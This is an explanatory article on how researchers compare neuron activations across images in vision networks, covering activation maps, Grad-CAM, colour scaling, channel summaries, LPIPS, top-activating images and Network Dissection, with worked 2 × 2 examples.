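# Comparing neuron activations across images in vision networks

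## What an activation map of one image shows

Researchers compare neuron activations across images to study what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Such a network passes the pixels of an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer gives a probability for each class in the training data, such as "Labrador retriever". Unlike pixels and class probabilities, the numbers in between, called activations, have no plain meaning, so researchers draw them as pictures to work out what each one registers. The most common of these pictures is the activation map, a heat map that shows where in one image a learned filter gives a high output. The map doesn't show whether the filter responds similarly to other images, but most methods that compare images start from these maps or from the same numbers arranged differently.

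### From a picture to a block of numbers

The classic image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small arrays of weights that training has set. The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU operation, for "rectified linear unit"). For filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ the output is

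$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,u,v} w^k_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $w^k$ and $b_k$ are the filter's weights and constant, $u$ and $v$ run over the filter's height and width, and $c$ runs over the input's channels, which for a colour photograph are red, green and blue. The number $A^k_{ij}$ is one activation. All the outputs of one filter together form one channel of the new layer.

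A filter covers a small area of its input but all of its channels. Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, trained a small network to tell two kinds of white blood cell apart. Each of the 32 filters in its first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels in two colour channels, so it has 18 weights. A filter in the second layer also covers 3 × 3 positions but spans all 32 first-layer channels, so it has 288 weights and can respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. Webb and colleagues printed the weights and learned almost nothing from them, which is a good reason to look at the filters' outputs instead.

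AlexNet, which was used in much early visualisation work, illustrates the proportions. *filter visualization.ipynb*, a demonstration notebook for the Caffe software, lists the block sizes for the first four convolutional layers of a network of this type. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) gives the size for the fifth.

| Stage | Height × width | Channels | Numbers in the block |
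|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 227 × 227 | 3 | 154,587 |
| conv1 | 55 × 55 | 96 | 290,400 |
| conv2 | 27 × 27 | 256 | 186,624 |
| conv3 and conv4 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 each |
| conv5 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 43,264 |

Activation maps shrink in height and width because some layers move their filters several pixels at a time and others pool, keeping only the largest value in each small window.

Taking one channel of such a block at every position gives an activation map, which in conv5 is a 13 × 13 grid of numbers. Taking every channel at one position gives an activation vector, which in conv5 is a list of 256 numbers. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen) calls these two slices "channel activations" and "spatial activations". The meaning of "neuron" varies more. In a convolutional layer it usually means a whole channel, since one filter computes all of it, but some authors use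 it for one channel at one position. In a fully connected layer, a neuron is a single unit, which takes input from every number in the layer before. Such a layer has no positions, so an image produces one activation vector and no activation map.

### One channel over all positions

The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski and colleagues released with their paper, shows each channel in a layer as a small greyscale map. For conv5, it tiles 256 maps in a 16 × 16 grid, in arbitrary order. It accepts a live webcam feed, so a user can move or hold up an object and watch which tiles brighten. Channel 151 brightened for human faces, a cat's face and lions in a photograph, even as size, pose and lighting changed. The team trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has no class for faces.

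Yosinski and colleagues present such findings as intuitions gained from using the tool, which seems appropriate because a handful of scenes cannot establish how often a channel misses a face or responds to something else. For example, channel 2 of the same layer responds most strongly to dog faces, but in one webcam scene it was also active over the flowers on a blanket.

A 13 × 13 grid is too coarse to lay directly over a photograph, so software first enlarges it, often by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest values. The software then lays the enlarged map over the image as a transparent layer of colour. The map looks smooth but contains no more detail than the original 169 values, each of which covers a square about 17 pixels wide. Webb and colleagues found that viewing maps directly works well in early layers, before the grids become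 too pixelated.

How bright a spot looks depends on the colour scale. Activations have no units (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019), so whoever draws the map must choose which value gets full brightness. Webb and colleagues scaled each channel separately, so the strongest point of a weak channel looks as bright as that of a strong one. In *CAManim* (2023), Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues drew the same map from an early layer of DenseNet161 twice, scaled first to that layer's minimum and maximum and then to the whole network's. Fine patterns that stood out in the first version were fainter in the second.

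The activation at a bright spot also depends on more of the image than the spot covers. The receptive field of a position is the part of the input image that can affect the activation there. With 3 × 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, it measures 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 × 5 in the second, and pooling makes it grow faster. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have filters 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 positions wide. The first filter moves four pixels at a time, and pooling windows 3 wide, moving two steps at a time, follow the first and second layers. One position in conv5 therefore has a receptive field of 163 × 163 pixels in an image 227 pixels wide. The enlarged map colours a 17-pixel square for that position, but the pattern responsible may lie anywhere in an area more than eighty times as large, so the edge of a bright spot does not reliably show the outline of the thing detected.

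### Maps weighted by class

Nor does an activation map indicate whether a channel had any bearing on the network's answer. A face channel can respond strongly in a photograph that the network labels "bow tie", whether or not the face contributed to that label. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, produces heat maps that address this question, and readers easily confuse them with activation maps because they look much the same. (Kaczmarek and colleagues call their own maps of this family "activation maps".)

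The method begins with a class $c$ and the network's score for it, $y^c$, taken before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. For every cell of every channel in the last convolutional layer, it computes the gradient, meaning how fast the score would rise if that activation rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ positions of channel $k$ gives that channel a weight, and the Grad-CAM map is the weighted sum of all the activation maps with negative values set to zero:

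$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The last step discards regions that count against the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, although both are computed from the same activation maps.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with human annotations. On VGG-16, another widely used network, 56.5% of the top predictions failed the test, against 61.1% for an older method based on pixel gradients. Some of these failures occurred because VGG-16 named the wrong class, as it did for 30.4% of the images, but the maps are still only a rough guide to location. A more basic problem for studying single neurons is that a Grad-CAM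 map sums over hundreds of channels, so different neurons may produce similar maps for two images.

### All channels at one position

An activation map shows where a response occurred but not what caused it. Feature visualisation tries to show the cause with a synthetic image. Software starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise a chosen activation, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. The target can be a channel, a single position in it or a whole activation vector. Without constraints, the process produces high-frequency noise that causes a strong activation but resembles no photograph. Yosinski and colleagues therefore shrank the pixel values and blurred the image between steps, and others jitter, rotate or rescale it at random. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that the technique separates what causes an activation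 from what merely tends to accompany it in photographs. However, one run yields only one extreme example. When Olah and colleagues added a term that forced several results to differ, a single neuron in the network GoogLeNet produced images of cats, foxes and car bodies. A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of content is called polysemantic, and a bright spot on its map could indicate any of them.

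*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses feature visualisation to display a layer position by position. Each cell of its activation grid contains a small image synthesised to produce the activation vector at that position. The cell's area reflects the vector's magnitude, so positions with weak activations have small cells. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the neurons with the largest activations include ones whose synthetic images resemble floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. Grids from early layers show mostly edges, and those from later layers show shapes and parts of objects.

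The grid gives an overview but loses detail, because each cell blends everything the channels register at that position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore also slices the block by channel, so that pointing at a channel brings up its map over the photograph. But a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of individual activations, too many for anyone to inspect. As a compromise, the article uses matrix factorisation to rewrite the block as a sum of a few groups of channels and positions that tend to be active together. Those groups fit only one image, so the next image needs a new set. A larger doubt, which the article acknowledges, is whether a neuron keeps a fairly consistent meaning from one image to the next. The whole display assumes that it does, and a picture of a single image can't test this.

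Activation vectors can also be treated as points in a space with one axis per channel. Nobody can view a space of 256 or 512 axes, so dimensionality reduction places the points on a plane while trying to keep similar vectors together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and plots each vector by its position along the two. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) instead moves the points gradually until vectors that were close neighbours in the full space are also neighbours on the plane. A setting called perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, determines roughly how many neighbours count, and changing it can alter the plot radically. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works from neighbours, runs faster on large collections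 and, according to its inventors, often preserves the large-scale arrangement better. Webb and colleagues warn that the area of a cluster in a t-SNE plot and the distance between well-separated clusters generally mean nothing.

### What changes in vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. Layers alternate between attention, which passes information between tokens, and small fully connected networks that process each token separately. The outputs still form a block, with patches as positions, and a neuron's activation map is its value at every patch. However, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so the receptive field no longer narrows down where a response came from.

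In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norm (vector length) of each output token in the largest version of DINOv2. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of the tokens exceeded 150, mainly on patches of uniform background that closely resembled their neighbours. The team then trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. They identified the model of an aircraft in the picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called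 registers, the tokens for image patches no longer had high norms.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm patch tokens to particular neurons. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, they averaged each neuron's activation at the high-norm patches over 1,000 ImageNet images and found fewer than ten neurons with consistently large values. The activation maps of these neurons match the high-norm patches almost perfectly. When the researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choosing and set the neuron's activation to zero elsewhere, the high norm moved to that patch. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be. Moving the activations to an added blank token removed the high norms from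 the image patches without retraining, whereas deleting the activations cut the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

In an affected transformer, a bright patch in an empty sky may have nothing to do with the sky. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm outlier tokens in the original DINO, and found them in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. The cutoff for an outlier also has to suit the model, because norms differ in scale. Darcet and colleagues set it at 150 for DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues at 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the top 2% of norms as outliers. That rule adapts to any model, but it also picks out 2% of the tokens in a model that has no outliers, so it makes sense to check first whether the high norms form a separate group, as they do in DINOv2.

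## Why maps of different images cannot be compared directly

Placing a neuron's activation maps for two images side by side, the simplest way to check whether it responds similarly to both, is unreliable for four reasons. The same object usually lies at different positions in different images. Software often colours each map on its own scale, which hides differences in strength. These two problems arise even with a pair of tiny maps. A layer also has hundreds of channels, so there are soon more maps than a viewer can take in. Finally, an activation has no unit, so its value can be interpreted only relative to other activations.

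### An example with 2 × 2 maps

Suppose a channel responds to dog faces and its map has only two rows and two columns. Image A shows a dog at top left, image B shows an equally clear dog at bottom right, and image C shows a dog at top left that produces only a weak response:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

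To compare two maps by calculation, a program can subtract one from the other at every position, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The result is the Euclidean distance:

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx 5.66,\qquad d(A,C)=\sqrt{(4-1)^2}=3$$

By this measure, the moved dog is less similar to A than the faint one is. Even a map of four zeros, which an image with no dog would produce, is closer to A (a distance of 4) than B is. For any two equally strong responses that do not overlap, both add to the distance, so it is √2 times the distance from either map to an empty one. The distance is the same whether the dog has moved by one cell or across the whole picture.

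A measure that ignores strength, such as cosine similarity, doesn't help. It depends only on how the activation is spread over the map. Cosine similarity equals 1 for A and C, as if they were identical, and 0 for A and B, as if they had nothing in common.

Drawing the maps creates a different problem if software scales each one to its own maximum. A and C then look identical, with one fully bright cell at top left, although one response is four times as strong as the other. Separate colour scales like these mostly mislead people. Differences in position are mostly a problem for calculations, because a person comparing A and B would probably see that the same bright spot has moved.

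### What separate colour scales hide

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) measured how much using a separate scale for each image can distort the maps. Their maps show concepts, such as stripes, rather than single channels. Each map is a weighted sum of all the activation maps in a layer, and a channel's weight depends on how much more strongly it responds to examples of the concept than to random images. For a controlled test, they used a network trained on images with artificial tags. They drew concept maps for 200 images that contained a given tag and for 200 images of the same class without it. A map for an untagged image should be almost blank.

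Stretching each map between its own minimum and maximum guarantees a bright spot somewhere, whether or not the image contains what the map is meant to show. On a scale from 0 to 1, maps of untagged images stretched this way averaged 0.44 for the tag "C" and 0.27 for the tag "T". With the same limits for every image, the averages were 0.003 and 0.001. A third tag was uninformative because the network had not reliably learned it.

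On the tagged images, maps with separate colour scales and maps with shared limits located the tag about equally well. For "C", the overlap between the map and the true tag area scored 0.40 with separate scales and 0.43 with shared limits. Someone who looked only at these images would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the colour scale.

To compare one channel across images, the colour limits must be the same for every image, but they can either differ between channels or be the same for all of them. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) describes both options for heat maps that break an anomaly score into components. Giving each component its own maximum over the whole set of images brings out fine differences between images, while using one maximum for all components makes every heat map comparable in magnitude. In both cases the maximum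 is the 99th percentile of the values, so a few extreme values don't take up most of the colour range. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues scale the overlays in ChannelExplorer to the lowest and highest activation of any channel in the layer, which allows comparison between channels as well as images but can make a weak channel look blank.

Rescaling doesn't always change the conclusion. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) includes heat maps of features in language models, drawn with and without normalisation, that looked qualitatively similar. But finding this out requires drawing both versions, and a reader who sees only the normalised map cannot check.

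### Too many maps, and numbers without a unit

A shared scale makes two maps comparable, but few questions about a neuron involve only two maps. AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 channels, so fifty images produce 12,800 maps. Comparing every pair of images in every channel would mean looking at 313,600 pairs of maps.

Developers of several visualisation tools give the difficulty of comparing images as a reason for their work. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) introduces a system that counts the strongest channels for each class. They write that inspecting explanations of single images becomes tiresome after a handful. They add that users have to search for common elements by hand, since every image may contain different objects. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which introduces maps of many activation vectors, calls the restriction to a single input a "major weakness"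 of visualising activations. It rejects looking through activation grids one at a time, partly because people are bad at comparing many examples without some structure to guide them. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues add that people judge differences in magnitude poorly when reading them off several images.

These are arguments for a design, and finding out where the limit lies would take an experiment with viewers. The limit probably depends on the task. Checking whether one channel is active in twenty photographs seems manageable, but finding the three channels out of 256 that separate two breeds of dog does not.

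Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), whose *ACTIVIS* system shows average activations in a table, explain that activations for a single input are hard to interpret even when there are very few of them. In their example, a layer of 100 neurons yields 100 activations for one input, and none of those values has a specific meaning by itself. When a viewer compares the lists for several inputs, some neurons may stand out because they respond more strongly to certain inputs, or because their values are low whenever the input belongs to a certain class.

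The same applies to the 2 × 2 maps. The 4 in image A is a strong response only relative to the other values in the example, which are 0 and 1. If the channel reached 40 on photographs of cats, its responses to all three dogs would be weak, and "dog-face channel" would be a poor name for it. Activations have no unit, which is a reason to compare them across many images. They should come from the same neuron, because a 4 in one channel may not be as strong a response as a 4 in another.

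Comparing activation maps between networks is even harder. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted to know which networks had less noise in their activation maps. They could easily see the noise but found it difficult to compare its level between models. Adding a single block to a network before training, for example, tended to change the magnitudes of all its activations.

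### Replacing each map with one number

The usual remedy for differences in position is to discard the positions. A channel summary reduces a whole activation map to one number, most often its maximum or its mean. For channel $k$ with a map $H$ rows high and $W$ columns wide, these are

$$\max_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The maximum is 4 for image A, 4 for B and 1 for C. The moved dog now correctly counts as the same response and the faint dog as a weaker one. Summarizing also reduces each of the fifty images from 256 maps to 256 numbers, so all the images fit into one table.

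A fourth image, D, makes the drawback clear. The channel responds weakly to it, with an activation of 1 everywhere, perhaps because a furry blanket fills the picture. The table also includes the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations.

| Image | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear dog, top left | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B: clear dog, bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
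| C: faint dog, top left | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D: weak response everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The blanket and the clear dog have the same mean. Their maximums differ, but the blanket and the faint dog have the same maximum. The norm is different for all three, but D would have the same norm as a map with a single activation of 2. Any single number will be the same for some maps that differ, so the choice of summary depends on which differences matter.

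*Analyzing feature activations across datasets*, a set of course notes, lists the maximum, average, norm and variance as common ways to summarize a map and says that there is no single way to do so. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum to measure how strongly a concept is present in an image, and they thought the mean might dampen the values of relevant channels. They point out that a sum would instead indicate how many places in the image contain, say, a dog's ear. The same reasoning applies to the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of positions. In a 13 × 13 map, an activation of 4 at one position and 0 elsewhere has a mean of about 0.02, while a weak response of 0.1 at every position has a mean of 0.1. A small object in front of a large background can therefore have little effect on the mean.

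The maximum has the opposite weakness. It depends on a single position, so one stray value is enough to make a channel look active. This could matter in vision transformers with high-norm background patches, where the largest activation of some neurons may come from a patch of empty sky.

Both the mean and the maximum remain in use as summaries. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses the mean, so that each channel of a convolutional layer has a single number, as each unit of a fully connected layer does. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses the maximum for sequence inputs, scoring each unit by its strongest response at any position. In layers whose outputs can be negative, strong positive and negative responses may cancel out in the mean. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues avoid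 this by summarising absolute values, but their method then treats a strongly negative response like a strongly positive one.

A summary does not completely remove the effect of position. The example assumed that the dog produces exactly 4 wherever it stands, which a real network does not guarantee. Filters may move several pixels at a time, so a small shift in the dog's position changes which pixels line up with them. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) notes that max pooling inside the network makes responses more stable under shifts in some cases and more sensitive to small shifts in others.

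Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compared images with and without summarising their maps while building ChannelExplorer, which displays channel summaries and the overlap between images' strongest channels. They first computed the distances between two images' corresponding channels position by position and added them up. The totals for images of the same class were "nearly indistinguishable" from those for images of different classes. The classes separated more clearly when they summarised each map first.

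One would expect this from the 2 × 2 maps. Two photographs of hens rarely have the hen in the same place, so the distance between their maps is large even if the same channels respond equally strongly. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues describe the improvement in words but give no numbers, so it is hard to tell how large it was. Part of it may also come from their final similarity matrix, which counts shared strong channels instead of measuring distances.

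### When direct comparison works

All of this assumes that the images are unrelated photographs. If each position shows the same thing in both images, subtracting one map from the other is reasonable, as long as the maps use the same scale.

The clearest case is an image and a slightly altered copy of it. Xie and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. In one of their pairs, no pixel differed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 256, yet the network labelled a digital clock "space heater". They mapped the activation of one randomly selected channel for both versions. On the original image, the activation was mostly on informative parts, while on the altered copy it also spread over irrelevant areas. Nothing in the picture had moved, so the extra activation must come from the alteration. *RAIN* (2020) subtracts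 one map from the other to show where the response changed.

A widely used measure of image similarity rests on the same principle. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced, compares an image with a distorted version of it by passing both through a network. For images $I$ and $R$ the distance is

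$$d(I,R)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat F_l(I)_p-\hat F_l(R)_p\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat F_l(I)_p$ is the activation vector of image $I$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, rescaled to length 1. The weights $w_l$, one per channel, come from training on people's judgements of which images look alike, and $\odot$ means that each channel's difference is multiplied by its weight. The formula averages over the $N_l$ positions of a layer and adds up the layers. It subtracts before it averages, so it compares position 1 with position 1 and never with position 2. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) gives the same formula for comparing magnetic resonance scans with a reference. That makes sense for registered scans, in which software has already shifted and rotated one image until the anatomy lines up with the other.

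Some measures need more exact alignment than others. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested this on image patches 64 pixels wide by shifting the reference images a few pixels, too little to change how people would judge them. On a test of whether people notice a difference between two images, two older measures that compare corresponding places in the images lost about 18 points after a two-pixel shift. LPIPS lost about 7 points without its trained channel weights and 3 with them. It probably lost less because its later layers have coarse grids, where two pixels are only a fraction of a cell. Even so, *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) found that existing measures, including LPIPS, the most prominent, react to shifts that viewers don't notice.

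Images in some collections are already nearly aligned. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, are centred in a small square, so the top stroke of one 5 roughly lines up with the top stroke of another. The digits still vary in slant and size, and one way to deal with this is to estimate the difference before comparing them. *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) does this with the digit images themselves. It estimates the small transformation that would bring a digit closest to a reference pattern, then measures only the distance that remains.

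Software can now do something similar for photographs. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) finds corresponding points in two images and warps one image to fit the other. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors at each position and averages the results over the region visible in both images. This requires images that share a region, such as two views of the same street. Most images in an ImageNet class show different objects in different places, such as two dogs in two gardens, so they have no shared region.

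## Top-activating images and Network Dissection: one neuron over a whole dataset

The simplest way to compare many images is to rank them by how strongly one chosen neuron responds. A program runs every image through the network, reduces the chosen channel's activation map to one number, usually its maximum or mean, and sorts the images by that number. A viewer then looks at the first few, called the top-activating images, and tries to work out what they have in common.

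Ranking images by a summary of one neuron's activation map avoids most of the problems with comparing maps directly, and the viewer looks at perhaps nine images instead of thousands of maps. The choice of summary still affects the order, since the mean can give a furry blanket the same score as a clearly visible dog.

### What the top images have in common

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ranked images this way for a network similar to AlexNet. They randomly selected channels from layers 2 to 5 and showed each channel's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation images. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and coloured edges, and some in layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh. Some channels in layer 4 responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied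 poses.

The common element in nine photographs isn't always obvious. For one channel in layer 5, the image patches appeared to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus therefore also projected each activation back to the pixels. Their method sets all other activations in the layer to zero and runs the network's steps in reverse. It returns each value to the position that max pooling took it from, replaces negative values with zero and applies the filters backwards. The projections for this channel showed grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

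They also tested the projections by sliding a grey square across a few images and recording the total activation of the strongest layer-5 channel. This activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region the projection had picked out. In one image with several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the network's classification depended on the dog.

### Network Dissection

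With top-activating images, a person has to name what each neuron responds to, which is slow for a layer with hundreds of channels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming by comparing activation maps with image regions that people had already labelled.

The labels come from Broden, which combines several existing datasets. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, which range from colours and textures to objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

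The procedure begins by passing all the images through the network and collecting channel $k$'s activations at every position. From these it sets a single threshold $T_k$ for the channel, chosen so that only 0.5% of the activations exceed it:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each channel in AlexNet's conv5 has 169 positions per image, which gives about 10.7 million activations over Broden. Roughly 53,500 of them exceed the threshold, an average of less than one per image, so many images have none.

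The program then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation. Every pixel at or above the threshold becomes 1 and every other pixel 0. The result is a binary mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$, which the program compares with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the dataset before the division:

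$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have a label of the same category as $c$, because some source datasets lack some categories. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the channel gets the name of the one with the highest IoU.

The four 2 × 2 maps from the earlier example illustrate this. Their 16 activations are too few for a 0.5% threshold, so suppose the threshold is 2. Suppose also that the dog in image A covers both upper cells and the dogs in B and C cover one cell each.

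| Image | Activations | Cells in the mask | Cells labelled "dog" | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear dog | 4, 0, 0, 0 | top left | top left, top right | 1 | 2 |
| B: clear dog, moved | 0, 0, 0, 4 | bottom right | bottom right | 1 | 1 |
| C: faint dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | none | top left | 0 | 1 |
| D: blanket | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 4 |

The IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. Moving the dog doesn't lower the IoU, because the program compares each mask only with the labels of the same image. Summing before dividing also avoids a problem with image D, whose own IoU would be 0/0.

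The masks are comparable because all images share the same threshold. In every image, a pixel is in the mask if the activation there is among the channel's strongest 0.5%. If the threshold were each map's own maximum, every image would have a mask. The faint dog would count as a full detection and the blanket would fill all four cells, which would lower the IoU to 3/8. Setting the threshold separately for each channel also makes up for activations having no unit, since a channel whose activations reach 40 marks about the same share of the dataset as one whose activations reach 4.

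The fixed threshold limits how high a score can be, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. The mask covers about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept fills 5% of that area, the score can be at most about 0.005/0.05, or 0.1, even if the mask lies entirely inside the labelled regions. For concepts that fill more than about an eighth of the area, the limit falls below 0.04. (These limits are approximate because the sums leave out some images.) An IoU therefore depends partly on how large the concept is, so it is risky to rank neurons for different concepts by their scores. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared.

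### How many neurons match a concept

The conference slides for *Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) report results for an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene. Of the 256 channels in conv5, 81 counted as object detectors, for 40 different objects. Channels 144 and 200 both matched "mountain", with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. The training labels named scenes such as "kitchen" and "coast", so the network learned to detect objects without object labels.

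Bau and colleagues checked the names by showing paid online raters 15 images per channel, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They used only channels for which people had previously agreed on a description. In conv5, which had 194 such channels, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. The gap in conv1 is partly because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the channels there. A channel that responds consistently to something Broden doesn't label will also get a low score.

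The *Network Dissection* project page also has a catalogue of thirty channels from three networks, labelled "house", "dog", "train", "plant" and "airplane", with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. One "airplane" channel, number 759 in a late layer of GoogLeNet, responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets, according to the paper. The catalogue is useful for finding neurons to study, but each name is only the best match from a fixed list.

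In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) updated the method by replacing the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, which marks the regions of an image that contain a given concept. This let them test 1,825 concepts on images that nobody had labelled by hand, although any mistakes by the segmentation model affect the scores. They also raised the share of activations above the threshold from 0.5% to 1%, so their IoUs are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the 512 channels matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

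They then tested one of the names on ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. Channel 150 had matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. They classified an image as an aeroplane if the channel's maximum activation exceeded 23.4. This rule reached 85.6% accuracy, with aeroplanes and other objects weighted equally. A channel with a low IoU can therefore be fairly good at detecting whether an object is present, if not exactly where it is.

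The 2020 work also tested whether the network uses such channels. When the four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" were set to zero, the network's accuracy at telling whether a scene was a ski resort fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Those four channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting the top twenty to zero lowered this accuracy to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene types. Ranking images or measuring overlap can't show whether the network uses a channel, because both only record what a neuron responds to.

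### What the strongest activations leave out

The main criticism of top-activating images is that they show only the extreme end of a neuron's range. Nine of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are less than 0.02% of the set. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on cats and 7 on car bodies. If the collection contains enough cats, all nine top images will show cats, and a viewer will mistake a polysemantic neuron for a cat detector.

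Network Dissection uses far more images but has a milder form of the same problem. Its threshold discards 99.5% of the activations, so the faint dog in image C counts as no response. The method also gives each channel only its highest-scoring name, which hides other matches. Bau and colleagues point to a GoogLeNet channel that responds to both horses and dogs.

There is also direct evidence that a neuron's top images can look more consistent than its responses over the whole dataset are. Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of conv5 by a random rotation, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, which suggests that single neurons are much more meaningful than random mixtures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017)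 compared the best detectors before and after the rotation. For some concepts, such as heads, a mixture's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single neuron's. The raters who checked the names in 2017 would not have noticed such a difference, because they saw only the strongest regions.

The usual remedy is to sample images from the neuron's whole range of activations. A program sorts the images by activation as before, divides them into bands and shows a few random images from each. The bands can hold equal numbers of images or span equal ranges of activation. Bands with equal numbers of images show what a typical response looks like, but if most responses are weak, nearly all the bands will contain only weak ones. Bands that span equal ranges show more of the strong and middling responses, although the top band may hold only a handful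 of images.

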